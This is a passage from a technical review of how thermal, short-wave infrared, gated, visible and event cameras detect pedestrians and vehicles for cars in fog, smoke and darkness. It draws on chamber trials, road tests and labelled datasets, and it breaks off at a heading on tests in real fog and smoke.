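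The cameras failed at almost the same MOR at every distance, which loss along the path cannot explain on its own. If it could, a pedestrian at 10 m should stay visible in fog two and a half times as dense as the fog that hides one at 25 m. At an MOR of 12 m, the 18° camera even did worse at 10 m (59%) than at 25 m (100%). Part of the reason may be that a person at 10 m fills about 70% of that camera's image height, which makes the outline harder to recognise. But the heated plates, at 30 to 60°C, also faded to nearly the same grey when the MOR reached 10 m. The densest fog may have had larger droplets, water may have settled on the lenses, or the camera's automatic contrast adjustment may have broken down. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so it would be unsafe to assume that a camera that works at 25 m in an MOR of 13 m will work at 50 m in an MOR of 26 m.

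The electric car was harder to detect than the pedestrian. Detection reached 90% only when the MOR was at least 21 m with the 30° lens and 31 m with the 18° and 60° lenses. A parked electric car is close to air temperature, whereas a petrol car that has just been driven has a hot engine and exhaust. Three of the paper's nine authors work for ADASKY. The study used a visible camera for reference but did not score it, so the results show how well a thermal camera detects objects in fog but not how much better it is than a visible one.

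A trial of a commercial product in the same hall does compare visible and thermal cameras. QuadSight, from the Israeli company Foresight, has a pair of each and estimates distance from the difference between the two views in each pair. *Quadsight® Vision System in Adverse Weather* (Duthon, Edelstein and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a pedestrian and an electric car at 10, 17 and 25 m, by day and by night. Of the 84 runs, 36 were in fog, at MORs of 10, 20 and 50 m.

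Contrast in the thermal images barely changed in rain or fog until the MOR fell to 10 m, when the images became almost uniform. Contrast in the visible images dropped markedly once the MOR fell below 50 m. At 10 and 20 m, the thermal pair detected both targets better than the visible pair, and the pedestrian was again easier to detect than the car. The authors, two of whom work for Foresight, conclude that the system works well in all but very dense fog. They scored the thermal and visible pairs separately, so the trial does not show how much combining them would improve detection.

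The fog runs came straight after the rain runs, while the targets were still wet, which reduced their contrast. But the team chose fog with an average droplet size of 0.8 micrometres, which hardly affects a thermal camera, and natural fog is often less favourable.

### Short-wave infrared cameras

The two main tests of SWIR cameras in fog appear to contradict each other. For *Pedestrian Detection in Poor Visibility Conditions* (2013), Bertozzi, Fedriga and colleagues collected more than 10,000 images in different light and weather, including natural haze and fog. Their detector recognised people by the outlines of body parts and had been trained on visible photographs. In fog it found pedestrians only when they were close to the camera, and the team saw no improvement over visible images. In haze, distant mountains that were almost invisible in the wide-band image stood out in SWIR, but this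 does not help a car because haze hides things only at distances of kilometres. The paper supports its negative verdict with example images and no scores. The verdict is more credible, however, because the project aimed to develop a low-cost camera for cars that covered the visible and SWIR bands.

Twelve years later Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, concluded that SWIR does improve detection in fog. They filmed one person and one car in the Cerema hall with a visible camera and two SWIR cameras. One SWIR sensor used indium gallium arsenide, the established material, and the other used quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles that promise cheaper sensors. The fog sequence has 87 images and therefore 174 objects to find. These are the results with the detector YOLOv8:

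| Camera | Contrast stretched? | Objects found, of 174 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | no | 103 | 3 |
| SWIR, indium gallium arsenide | no | 78 | 4 |
| SWIR, indium gallium arsenide | yes | 110 | 6 |
| SWIR, quantum dots | no | 100 | 25 |
| SWIR, quantum dots | yes | 101 | 12 |

The better SWIR camera found seven more objects than the visible camera, and the other found two fewer. The team stretched the contrast of the SWIR images before detection, but not that of the visible images. Without stretching, both SWIR cameras found fewer objects than the visible one. Since fog mainly removes contrast, stretching would probably have helped the visible camera too, possibly enough to close the seven-object gap. With a second, slower detector, the quantum-dot camera found 120 objects but produced 111 false alarms, compared with 99 objects and 4 false alarms for the visible camera.

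A better argument from Mehra and colleagues is that, as the fog thickened, the detector kept finding something in the SWIR images for longer than in the visible ones. This is the most favourable evidence for SWIR in fog, but it comes from one scene during one build-up of fog, and the contrast stretching may account for it. A real SWIR advantage would also be surprising, because Cerema's own spectrometer measurements showed nearly the same extinction in both bands. The paper cites Bertozzi and colleagues among the works that have shown the advantages of SWIR in harsh weather, although they concluded that it brought no improvement in fog.

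Fog density cannot explain the disagreement, because neither paper reports scores at matched densities. The teams differ mostly in how they interpret small effects. Steinvall and colleagues had a similar difficulty outdoors. They expected SWIR to do at least as well as visible light in haze, but differences in quality between their cameras obscured the comparison. *RASMD* (2025) makes a larger test possible by providing 100,000 pairs of matched visible and SWIR images from roads in varied weather, and Mehra and colleagues plan to use it. SWIR cameras may be more useful against glare, for instance at a tunnel exit, than against fog.

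### Gated cameras

The evidence for gated cameras consists of pictures and contrast measurements. In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), who all worked for the carmaker Daimler, compared a gated near-infrared camera with a standard visible camera in the Cerema hall. They placed mannequins dressed as a man, a woman and a child, road signs, a tyre and a car in fog with visibilities between 10 and 60 m. The gated camera added up the light from 2,000 laser pulses for each image and recorded nothing closer than 13.5 m.

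At a visibility of 30 to 40 m, the visible camera showed only strongly reflective objects such as a construction sign, while the gated camera showed the mannequins at the far end of the hall. When the team added an oncoming car with its high beams on, scattered light hid everything near the car from the visible camera, even in thinner fog with a visibility of 50 to 60 m. The gated camera's narrow filter and very short exposures kept that light out of its image. This is the strongest result in the paper, because pedestrians beside oncoming cars are a common and dangerous situation at night.

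The comparison favours gating in one respect, because the test car lit the scene for the visible camera with high beams, and that camera would have done somewhat better with dipped beams or fog lamps. The team measured the information in each image, which rises with contrast and detail, and the gated camera scored higher at every visibility they plotted. They did not run a detector, so the result does not give a miss rate. Mannequins are a fair substitute for people here because both cameras record reflected light, but they would need heating in a test of a thermal camera.

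The team also used both of the hall's fog types, which have mean droplet diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres. At equal visibility, the visible camera lost about the same contrast in each, as expected from the physics. Some of the same researchers later made the Seeing Through Fog recordings, which cover gated cameras on real roads, mainly in combination with other sensors.

### Fog on real roads

The only road test with detection counts for thermal cameras in fog comes from California, where the transport department needs its tow trucks and snowplows to keep working when other traffic stops. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, mounted a visible camera and two thermal cameras side by side on the roof of a car and drove more than 1,000 miles, about 200 of them in severe weather. Most of the fog was around San Francisco and nearby Pacifica. One thermal camera was made by Teledyne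 FLIR, and the team trained a detector for it on thermal images. The other was made by the Chinese company InfiRay and had a built-in detector.

Naddaf-Sh, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infrared Vision Systems for Emergency Vehicle Driver Assistance in Low-Visibility Conditions*, report the share of all labelled objects, mostly vehicles, that each system found with a confidence of at least 0.7:

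| Condition | Visible | FLIR thermal | InfiRay thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 81% | 89% | 79% |
| Foggy day | 53% | 70% | 59% |
| Clear night | 70% | 89% | 80% |
| Foggy night | 37% | 83% | 63% |

On foggy nights the FLIR system found more than twice as many of its labelled objects as the visible one. By day its lead was smaller, and the visible camera had the higher mean average precision, at 86 against 71. The table uses a single confidence threshold, unlike average precision. The visible detector probably picked up many vehicles in fog but gave them confidences below 0.7. The team had also tuned that detector on some of its own road footage, which may have raised its scores.

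The team's report to the state, *Evaluation of Commercial Forward-Looking Infrared Driver Assistance Technology* (Naddaf Shargh, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures for pedestrians.

| Condition | Visible | FLIR thermal | InfiRay thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy day | 3 of 83 | 34 of 82 | 43 of 82 |
| Foggy night | 10 of 24 | 69 of 88 | 46 of 72 |

Even the better thermal system missed nearly half of the pedestrians in daytime fog. Fog only partly explains the visible camera's score of 3 out of 83, because its detector was weak even in clear weather. In the same report, it found just 26% of vehicles on a clear day. The later paper used a better detector.

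The night figures have the opposite bias and overstate how well the visible camera did. People labelled each camera's images separately, so a pedestrian nobody could see in the visible image did not count as a miss. If the visible camera was facing the same 88 pedestrians that the labellers saw in the FLIR images, it found 11% of them instead of 42%. The same flaw inflates the visible camera's results in the first table.

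In moderate fog by day, droplets on the visible camera's lens seemed to impair it more than the fog did. A visible camera can be mounted behind the windscreen, where wipers keep its view clear. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so a thermal camera has to be mounted outside, which is why the FLIR model has a heated window.

The InfiRay system also displayed its image about 0.15 seconds late, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel 4 m. The eight truck and plow operators who tried a thermal display rated it 3.6 out of 5 on average for usefulness in fog but 2.9 for reliability, and one called it a distraction.

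Naddaf Shargh and colleagues had earlier filled a tent measuring about 3 by 6 m with artificial fog. In the densest fog, the visible camera showed nothing usable, while both thermal cameras showed people and objects clearly. The team recorded the fog's density but did not publish it or the droplet size. They judged the images by eye, with the people and objects a few metres from the cameras.

### Does fog density explain the disagreements?

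The tests conflict on whether thermal cameras lose their advantage as fog thickens. Judd and colleagues found a thermal advantage in light to moderate fog, and Steinvall and colleagues found that wavelength hardly mattered in dense fog, which together suggest that they do. The other tests contradict this. The Cerema cameras detected nearly every pedestrian at MORs of 16 to 20 m, in denser fog than most drivers ever meet. The road tests, in which the car sometimes reached 80 km/h or more, produced the worst thermal scores for pedestrians.

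Droplet size accounts for much of the conflict between these results. The outdoor dense fogs that Steinvall and colleagues describe had large particles. The QuadSight trial used 0.8-micrometre droplets, and even the Cerema hall's "advection" fog, at a mean of 6 micrometres, is finer than typical natural advection fog. The chamber results are therefore probably close to the best case for thermal cameras. The fog around San Francisco is largely advection fog, so the road tests may have taken place in the kind least favourable to thermal cameras, but this is a guess because nobody measured the droplets there.

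The rest of the gap probably comes from how the tests were set up. In the road tests, pedestrians stood at any distance and were often partly hidden, and a detection counted only if its confidence score was at least 70%. At Cerema, the pedestrian stood in the open within 25 m, and a box with any label counted as a detection. None of these studies combined measured visibility and droplet size with many pedestrians at distances up to about 70 m, which a carmaker would need to predict how a thermal camera will perform in fog.

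### Smoke

None of these tests used smoke. The most common practical experience with thermal cameras in smoke comes from firefighters, who use hand-held ones to find people in buildings. They search slowly, at a range of a few metres, and a trained person interprets the picture. Their experience shows that body heat can get through thick smoke, but not how often a camera would miss a pedestrian 28 m ahead of a moving car. The fog in the Californian tent may have been more like smoke than natural fog, because fog machines usually produce very fine droplets.

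For driving, the prediction has to come from how smoke absorbs and scatters light. Suppose that smoke reduces visibility to 20 m entirely through absorption by soot, and that this absorption is inversely proportional to wavelength. At 28 m, a visible camera keeps 1.5% of the clear-air contrast, an NIR camera at 0.94 micrometres about 9%, a SWIR camera at 1.5 micrometres about 21% and a thermal camera about 79%. At 69 m, the thermal camera still keeps 57%. Scattering by fine smoke falls off even faster with wavelength, so longer wavelengths should have at least as large an advantage in real smoke. An NIR camera that relies on its own lamp keeps much less than 9%, because the light has to cross the smoke twice.

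These figures apply to cool, dry smoke that has drifted away from the fire. Bertozzi and colleagues note that dust and smoke particles can become large enough to obscure even SWIR images, and ash near a fire is coarse. Close to the flames, the glow of hot smoke also makes thermal cameras unreliable.

In the table below, "measured" means a team recorded the result with that type of camera, and "inferred" means the result follows from extinction physics alone.

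| Camera | Fog with small droplets | Fog with large droplets | Cool, drifting smoke | Smoke close to a fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Measured: contrast falls sharply below an MOR of 50 m | Measured: same loss at equal visibility | Inferred: worst of the five | Inferred: as in cool smoke, with added glare from flames |
| NIR with a steady lamp | Inferred: little or no gain over visible | Inferred: little or no gain | Inferred: modest gain in thin smoke | Inferred: modest gain at best |
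| Gated NIR | Measured: clearer images than visible at 20–60 m visibility, no detection scores | Inferred: similar to small droplets | Inferred: better than a steady lamp, limited by lost light | Inferred: as in cool smoke |
| SWIR | Measured: 101 and 110 objects found, against 103 for visible | Inferred: no gain | Inferred: clear gain over visible in fine smoke | Inferred: less gain where ash is coarse |
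| Thermal | Measured: at least 90% of pedestrian images within 25 m from an MOR of 13–16 m, except with a 90° lens; failure at 10 m | Inferred: little or no gain, with outdoor transmission measurements in support | Inferred: best by a wide margin | Inferred: unreliable, because hot smoke glows |

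## Which camera finds people and vehicles best in the dark?

On a clear night, nearly all the light that a pedestrian reflects towards the camera reaches it, unlike in fog, but there is very little light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about the square root of N from one image to the next. Suppose a wall gives 130 electrons per pixel and a pedestrian in front of it gives 100. The difference of 30 is about three times the noise, so the pedestrian stands out. With a tenth of the light, the wall gives 13 and the pedestrian 10. The pedestrian is still 23% darker than the wall, but the difference of 3 is no larger than the noise, even without counting the noise the sensor adds.

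As in fog, stretching the contrast also amplifies the noise, so the camera needs more light. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture. When the test car that Cho and colleagues describe turns at 20 degrees a second, an exposure of one-thirtieth of a second smears the visible camera's picture by about 18 pixels, nearly two-thirds of the width of a person 28 m away.

### How far headlamps reach

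Low beams reach only about 60 m because their upper edge slopes downwards. If the lamp sits 0.65 m above the road and the edge drops by 1 cm per metre, the beam meets the road at 65 m. At 28 m the edge is only 0.37 m high, so the main beam lights a pedestrian's shins and only stray light reaches the rest. The beam points higher on the kerb side, so a pedestrian crossing from the oncoming side is harder to see than one crossing from the kerb.

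Clothing matters as much as the lamp. The light reaching a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance from the car, and the pedestrian's brightness in the image is proportional to that light and to the share the clothes reflect. In the same part of the beam, a coat that reflects 5% of the light therefore looks as bright at 30 m as one that reflects 50% does at 95 m, so the darker coat cuts the range to about a third.

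A car that first detects a pedestrian at 60 m can stop in time from about 92 km/h on a dry road, but only from about 63 km/h on a slippery one. High beams extend detection to 150 m, which raises those speeds to about 153 and 102 km/h. Official night braking tests specify which beam is used. A system that needs high beams is weakest on busy roads, where drivers have to dip them.

Newer visible sensors recover some of the missing light. In an ordinary colour camera, each pixel's filter passes roughly a third of the visible light. Li and colleagues describe automotive sensors that replace the green filters with clear ones, or that make three pixels in four clear and keep a red filter on the fourth, which is enough to pick out red traffic lights. A clear pixel collects up to three times as much light, which would extend the range by a factor of up to about 1.7 (the square root of three) where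 the beam reaches, though colours would be less accurate. A dynamic range of 120 decibels also helps to keep a pedestrian visible next to an oncoming car's headlamps. On lit streets even older cameras work fairly well, because they automatically lengthen the exposure until the picture looks bright. The comparisons below mostly used general-purpose cameras, so they probably understate what the best automotive ones can do, by an unknown amount.

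### Thermal at 165 m, near-infrared at 59 m

Li and colleagues report that pedestrians can be detected at night from 165 m with a thermal camera and from 59 m with an NIR camera that has its own lamp. Both figures come from a 2004 University of Michigan report by Tsimhoni, Bärgman and colleagues, *Pedestrian Detection with Near and Far Infrared Night Vision Enhancement*. The study measured the distances at which people watching a video pressed a key, and did not test an automatic detector.

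The team drove a car with a thermal camera and a near-infrared (NIR) camera near the grille through Ann Arbor between 1 and 3 a.m. on a July night. Five volunteers stood at the right-hand edge of the road on each of six routes, for a total of 30 pedestrians to find. The thermal camera had 320 × 240 pixels, about a quarter as many as a typical one today. The NIR camera was a small monochrome model that used the car's high beams, which were filtered to block most visible light. Sixteen people, half under 30 and half over 60, later watched the recordings in a laboratory.

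On average, the viewers saw each of the 30 pedestrians from 25 to 206 m farther away in the thermal video than in the NIR video. They missed pedestrians 1% of the time in the thermal video and 6% in the NIR video, and older viewers accounted for 27 of the 29 NIR misses. False alarms were about equally common in both videos. The team kept oncoming headlamps, which dazzle an NIR camera but not a thermal one, away from the pedestrians, removing one of NIR's disadvantages.

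The length of clear road ahead explained 61% of the variation in the thermal camera's detection distances and almost none of the variation in the NIR camera's, so bends and obstacles often limited the thermal camera, while something else limited the NIR camera. Tsimhoni and colleagues suspected clutter, because the more natural-looking NIR picture also shows more things that are not pedestrians. Clothing was not the main limit, since all but one of the roughly 30 garments they checked looked bright in NIR, including some that were black to the eye.

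The 165 m figure does not carry over directly to a car that brakes by itself. At that distance a person covered fewer than ten pixels of the thermal image. A viewer who expects pedestrians can react to a small bright dot, but a detector has to distinguish a person from a warm lamp or an animal. The viewers also had no other task, whereas a driver could only have glanced at the screen. Both technologies have improved since, and Tsimhoni and colleagues expected that future NIR systems might do better. The finding that thermal had a longer range than NIR is better supported than the ratio of nearly three to one.

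Thermal imaging also helped in tests with drivers. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) found that most of the lighting and vision systems it compared gave no significant gain over halogen low beams. The exception was a thermal system, which let drivers see pedestrians and cyclists in dark clothing from significantly farther away. Thermal imaging did not help with every object, though. In another FHWA study, drivers noticed a tyre tread at similar distances with thermal, NIR and low beams.

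Short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras may have one advantage at night, because the sky glows faintly at wavelengths of 1.4 to 1.8 micrometres. Event cameras depend on the same scarce reflected light as visible cameras.

### Visible against thermal, by day and by night

For most of the past decade, researchers have compared colour and thermal cameras on recordings from the Korean institute KAIST. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015) introduced these recordings in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*. They filmed from the roof of a car, using a beam splitter (a partly reflecting plate) to give both cameras the same view. The collection has 95,328 matched image pairs and 1,182 different pedestrians.

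Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained the same type of detector separately on each kind of image and counted the pedestrians each one found with a confidence above 0.5.

| Time | Pedestrians | Found in visible | Found in thermal | Found only in visible | Found only in thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,003 | 1,066 (53%) | 896 (45%) | 346 | 176 |
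| Night | 754 | 248 (33%) | 425 (56%) | 44 | 221 |

At night the thermal camera's detector also raised fewer false alarms than the visible camera's, 0.47 per image against 0.58, so its lead did not come from guessing more freely. By day the visible camera did better, which the paper attributes to good lighting and the effect of sunlight on thermal images. Neither detector was good by present standards, and even at night the thermal one missed 44% of the pedestrians.

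Some of those errors were in the labels. The people who drew the original boxes had overlooked many pedestrians, so finding one of them counted as a false alarm. *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2018) scored the same detectors against the old and corrected labels. Over day and night together, the corrections lowered the log-average miss rate of the visible detector from 43% to 35% and that of the thermal detector from 41% to 23%. The thermal detector probably improved more because many of the overlooked pedestrians showed up well only in the thermal image. On the corrected labels, none of the paper's six ways of combining the images beat the thermal camera alone at night. Researchers still use KAIST, as *Strip-Fusion* (2026) does, though it too calls the raw labels noisy.

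Newer work shows how much the result depends on the labels. *A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark* (Rizwan, Khan and Kamran, 2026) uses a driving dataset from the camera maker FLIR that had labels only for its thermal images. Three people labelled the visible images from scratch, marking only what they could see there. In the daytime training images they drew 81% as many boxes as the thermal labels contain, and in the night images only 39%. The cameras' different fields of view may explain some of the daytime gap but not the drop at night. In 81 of the images, all night scenes, the annotators could see nothing to label, although the thermal version had at least five boxes.

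As in the Californian road tests, such labels make the visible camera look better at night than it is. One small detector had an AP, averaged over overlap thresholds, of 44 on the visible night images and 40 on the thermal ones, although the thermal test images contained an average of 8.8 objects and the visible ones 5.7. Rizwan and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank the sensors.

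With that caution, people are easier to detect in thermal images in most recent driving collections. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, present 4,000 image pairs from the roads around Grenoble in all seasons. Two of the five authors work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors and funded the work. The table gives their AP for people at 50% overlap on each collection, with a detector trained and tested on that same collection. All the collections were filmed at least partly from cars.

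| Collection | Thermal | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| LYNRED | 60 | 51 |
| FLIR ADAS | 80 | 70 |
| FLIR Aligned | 81 | 64 |
| M3FD | 86 | 77 |

On the LYNRED images, the thermal camera scored higher than the visible camera, even though the visible images had four times as many pixels. Its lead in the dark is probably larger than in these scores, because they combine day and night images and the annotators again labelled the thermal and visible images separately.

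A detector using a visible camera can miss most people at night, even after retraining. In *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026), Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues drove for 60 hours around Espoo and Helsinki with a visible and a thermal camera side by side. A standard detector, trained on ordinary photographs, found 15% of the 1,173 people in their visible test images. They then used a thermal detector to label 51,483 image pairs automatically, copied its boxes to the visible images and trained the visible detector on those. Average precision at 50% overlap rose from 19.9 to 28.2, and the share of people found rose to 21%.

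So the visible images contained information that the standard detector had not learned to use, but even the improved version missed about four people in five. Many of them were far away, perhaps beyond the distance at which a car in town has to react. The visible camera was also an industrial model with a very wide lens. The study did not score the thermal detector on the same streets, so it does not show how many of those people a thermal camera would have found.

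### Vehicles are a different target

A moving vehicle usually has its lights on, and they stay bright in the image at distances where a pedestrian's coat is lost in noise. Number plates and rear reflectors also send headlamp light back towards the car it came from. A reflector that is a hundred times as bright as white cloth at the same distance still looks as bright as the cloth when the reflector is ten times as far away. Visible and NIR cameras can both use these reflections, although very bright ones can flood an NIR image.

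The labels from Rizwan and colleagues fit this explanation. Across all their training images, day and night, the visible labels include 76% as many cars as the thermal labels but only 44% as many people. This suggests that a visible camera loses people sooner than it loses cars.

A thermal camera detects a moving vehicle by its warm engine, exhaust and tyres. This helps explain why the better thermal system led on clear nights in the Californian tests, where most of the objects were vehicles. A car that has stood for hours, like the electric car in the Cerema fog tests, lacks this heat. It may still show up because painted metal and glass reflect some of the cold night sky. A bonnet at 10°C that emits 90% as much radiation as a perfect emitter, and reflects a sky at −40°C, looks about 4 degrees colder than it is. Under cloud, which is much warmer than a clear sky, most of that difference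 disappears.

Bicycles are also poor thermal targets. In Rizwan and colleagues' thermal images, they were the hardest of the common classes to detect, with an AP of 15.6 for the same small detector, even though the rider is warm. The hardest vehicle for both kinds of camera to detect is probably an unlit trailer stopped across the lane, because it has cooled to air temperature and few of its reflectors face the approaching car.

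### Three cameras, and what happens when one is missing

Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, compared visible, near-infrared and thermal images of the same scenes. They collected 8,281 sets of three matched images between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. in winter, spring and summer, and used 1,255 sets for testing. The cameras were mounted on pan-and-tilt units or carried by a drone, which took 852 of the sets from at least 50 m up.

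The detector has to work with whichever images it receives. A single feature extractor processes all of them, so the network needs no separate branch for each camera. A small router then outputs a 1 or a 0 for each camera, depending on whether its image is present. Another module uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to emphasise regions likely to contain people. Finally, the network passes information between each pair of available images, with six one-way exchanges when all three are present and two when one is missing. The table gives AP for the paper's preferred feature extractor.

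| Images available | AP at 50% overlap | AP averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 77.0 | 32.0 |
| NIR | 72.6 | 29.8 |
| Thermal | 92.8 | 51.4 |
| Visible and NIR | 91.6 | 50.3 |
| NIR and thermal | 96.5 | 57.7 |
| Visible and thermal | 96.1 | 58.3 |
| All three | 97.1 | 60.1 |

Removing the visible or the NIR image lowers the averaged score by about two points, while removing the thermal image lowers it by almost ten. With all three feature extractors tested, the thermal camera alone scores slightly higher on that measure than the other two together. NIR helps most when there is no thermal camera, raising the visible camera's averaged score from 32.0 to 50.3. Some of that gain may come from the network, though, because the paper labels only the combinations as results of its full network.

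The team also adapted five existing detectors to take a third image. The best of them reached 57.0 on the averaged score, and one fell to 13.8, which the team attributes to its fixed fusion weights. The team's own network scored 56.1 when it simply joined the features from the three cameras, so its more elaborate modules add about four points.

The results have three gaps for use in cars. Bie and colleagues give no separate score for night, so the visible camera's small lead over NIR may come entirely from the daytime images. Every image contains at least one pedestrian, so the results don't show how often false detections would make a car brake on an empty road. Finally, the router learned to detect missing images, but a camera on a dark road still delivers an image, and a bad image is harder to recognise than a missing one.

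### Where thermal cameras fail at night

Thermal crossover depends on how warm the surroundings are, not on how dark it is. At road temperatures, thermal radiation at 10 micrometres changes by about 1.6% per degree, so contrast shrinks steadily as the background approaches the temperature of skin and clothes. Asphalt and masonry store heat and can stay warm for hours after a hot day. A pedestrian may then appear brighter than the grass, darker than the road and invisible against a wall of similar temperature.

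Pedestrians should disappear completely from a thermal image only briefly and locally, because a good uncooled sensor resolves temperature differences of a few hundredths of a degree. A detector may fail before that point if most of the pedestrians in its training images were brighter than their background. Thermal cameras usually work better at night. The small detector that Rizwan and colleagues tested had a thermal AP of 40 at night and 27 by day, and they think the cooler background may explain the difference. The Michigan recordings were made on a July night, but after 1 a.m., when the roads had had time to cool. Arbez and colleagues filmed at air temperatures from 3.7 to 30°C and show how the contrast fades in the heat, but they do not report detection scores by temperature, so it is still unclear how many pedestrians a car would miss on a warm evening.

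Cold weather causes a milder problem. If a winter coat insulates three times as well as the layer of air around it, its surface temperature is a quarter of the way from air temperature to skin temperature, or about 8°C when the air is at 0°C and the skin is at 33°C. The 8°C difference between coat and air is still far above the sensor's noise, but the face and hands are much brighter than the coat, so the person no longer looks like one evenly warm figure. Bie and colleagues note the same fading of the upper body in their winter images.

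Low resolution is partly due to the choice of lens. The widest lenses give a pedestrian at 69 m only nine pixels. Arbez and colleagues used lenses with horizontal fields of view of 42° and 30°, which by their formula give an adult at that distance about 21 and 30 pixels, respectively, and a child 1 m tall about 12 and 17. But with a narrower view, a pedestrian stepping out from the side appears later.

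A thermal camera does not record colour, whatever its lens, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. It also cannot read a speed limit, and it shows brake lights poorly because modern lamps give off little heat in the direction they shine. It can warn of a person ahead, but a car still needs another camera to follow the road.

The windscreen is the most practical obstacle to using a thermal camera in a car. Behind ordinary glass, the camera would record mostly the heat of the glass, so Bouzoulas and colleagues put theirs on the roof, and the Michigan team placed theirs near the grille. A camera outside needs protection from stones, dirt and ice, and one in the grille sits low, where the car in front hides more of the road. Suppliers have begun to develop windscreens with an insert that lets thermal radiation through, so that a thermal camera can sit beside the visible one in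 the area the wipers keep clean.

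## What do event cameras add, and where do they fall short?

Most of an event camera's strengths and weaknesses follow from the rule that determines when its pixels fire. Unlike a thermal camera, it can work behind an ordinary windscreen, but it needs light, as a visible camera does.

### The event rule

Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event. It fires again when the current logarithm, L, differs from the stored one by more than a threshold C:

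|L(now) − L(last event)| > C

The pixel then stores the new value and compares later brightness against it. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, state the rule in this form. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, simulated a camera with a threshold C of about 0.25. If the logarithm is natural, brightness has to rise by about 28% or fall by about 22% to trigger an event.

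When a pedestrian walks in front of a wall that is three times as bright, the logarithm of the brightness at a pixel crossed by the pedestrian's edge changes by ln 3, or 1.10, which is enough for four events. With a tenth of the light, the wall is still three times as bright, so the pixel still produces four events. This is why the camera works across such a wide range of light. It also has no exposure time, so a moving edge leaves a sharp track. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, gives the timing resolution as 1 to 10 microseconds. In dim light the pixel's circuit responds more slowly, because a weak current takes longer to charge it.

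This rule is a problem for braking, because anything on a collision course stays at nearly the same bearing from the car and so barely moves across the image. Suppose a car with the event camera from Cho and colleagues' test car is doing 100 km/h, and a pedestrian half a metre wide is standing 69 m ahead. The pedestrian is four pixels wide in the image, and each side of the outline moves outwards by 0.8 pixels per second. In a tenth of a second, that changes the brightness of a pixel on the edge by about 5%, well short of the threshold.

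In practice, the pedestrian's legs move and the car shakes. A pitch of only 0.1 degrees shifts the whole image by about a pixel, which is enough to trigger events along the pedestrian's outline. It also triggers events along trees and kerbs, and *Low Latency Pedestrian Detection Based on Dynamic Vision Sensor and RGB* (Huang, Allebosch and colleagues) describes how hard it is to tell events caused by the car's own motion from those caused by moving objects. When the car is stationary, only the events from moving objects remain.

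Noise is the second weakness. The signal from a pixel that collects 100 electrons varies by about 10% from moment to moment, which is safely below the threshold. At 10 electrons it varies by about 32%, so the pixel fires at random even if nothing moves. Raising the threshold suppresses this noise but also the fainter edges. *Noise2Params* (2026) uses the noise to work out the camera's properties, by filming evenly lit, motionless surfaces in a dark room.

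Flickering lamps also trigger many unwanted events. A lamp on 50 Hz mains flickers 100 times a second. If its light swings between full and half strength, each pixel it illuminates fires twice on the way up and twice on the way down, or 400 times a second. A lit patch of 100,000 pixels would produce 40 million events a second, about three times the peak in Feng and Zhou's simulated driving scenes. *ViViD++* (2022) shows street lamps leaving artefacts in the event data and hiding nearby objects. Its event camera also picked up the flashes of an infrared motion-tracking system until the team fitted a filter. A car with a pulsed infrared lamp could have the same problem. Feng and Zhou recommend using the anti-flicker filters that sensor makers build in.

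### What fog does to the rule

By day, fog adds the same amount of light to the pedestrian and the wall, which brings the ratio of their brightnesses closer to one. Suppose again that the pedestrian is one-tenth as bright as deep fog, the wall is three-tenths as bright, and the MOR is 50 m. Koschmieder's law gives the brightness of each at any distance, and the event rule gives the number of events when the edge between them crosses a pixel.

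| Distance | Change in the logarithm | Events at C = 0.25 | Events at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.10 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 m | 0.37 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 m | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 m | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 m | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

In fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 50 m, the pedestrian's edge stops triggering events beyond about 8 m at the usual threshold and about 17 m at the more sensitive one. For the edge to trigger events at 28 m, the dry-road stopping distance from 60 km/h, the MOR would have to be about 180 m at the usual threshold and 80 m at the more sensitive one. In the best case, a perfectly black object against open fog, the edge triggers events out to 25 m and 39 m respectively at an MOR of 50 m.

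An ordinary visible camera should do better here. At 28 m the wall is still 4.5% brighter than the pedestrian, while random noise in a pixel holding 10,000 electrons is only about 1%. The recorded image therefore keeps the difference, and software can amplify it. An event pixel discards the difference before software can use it. This is an argument from physics, and real event pixels vary in their thresholds, so a few would fire at lower contrast.

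Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Events to Clarity*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same scattering formula. They show that haze compresses the range between the brightest and darkest points of a scene, and infer that a sensor with a high dynamic range is essential. But a compressed scene fits easily within an ordinary camera's range. It requires a sensor that can register small differences in brightness, which an event camera with a threshold of 10 or 25% does poorly.

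Their tests are weak evidence for performance in real haze, and neither involved detecting objects. They trained a network to remove haze from visible images with the help of events. On a standard indoor test set, adding simulated events raised its image-fidelity score from 30.2 to 34.1 decibels. They also flew a drone with a real event camera through heavy pollution at heights of 80 to 120 m, and judged the 30 minutes of footage by eye.

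### Tests in real fog and smoke

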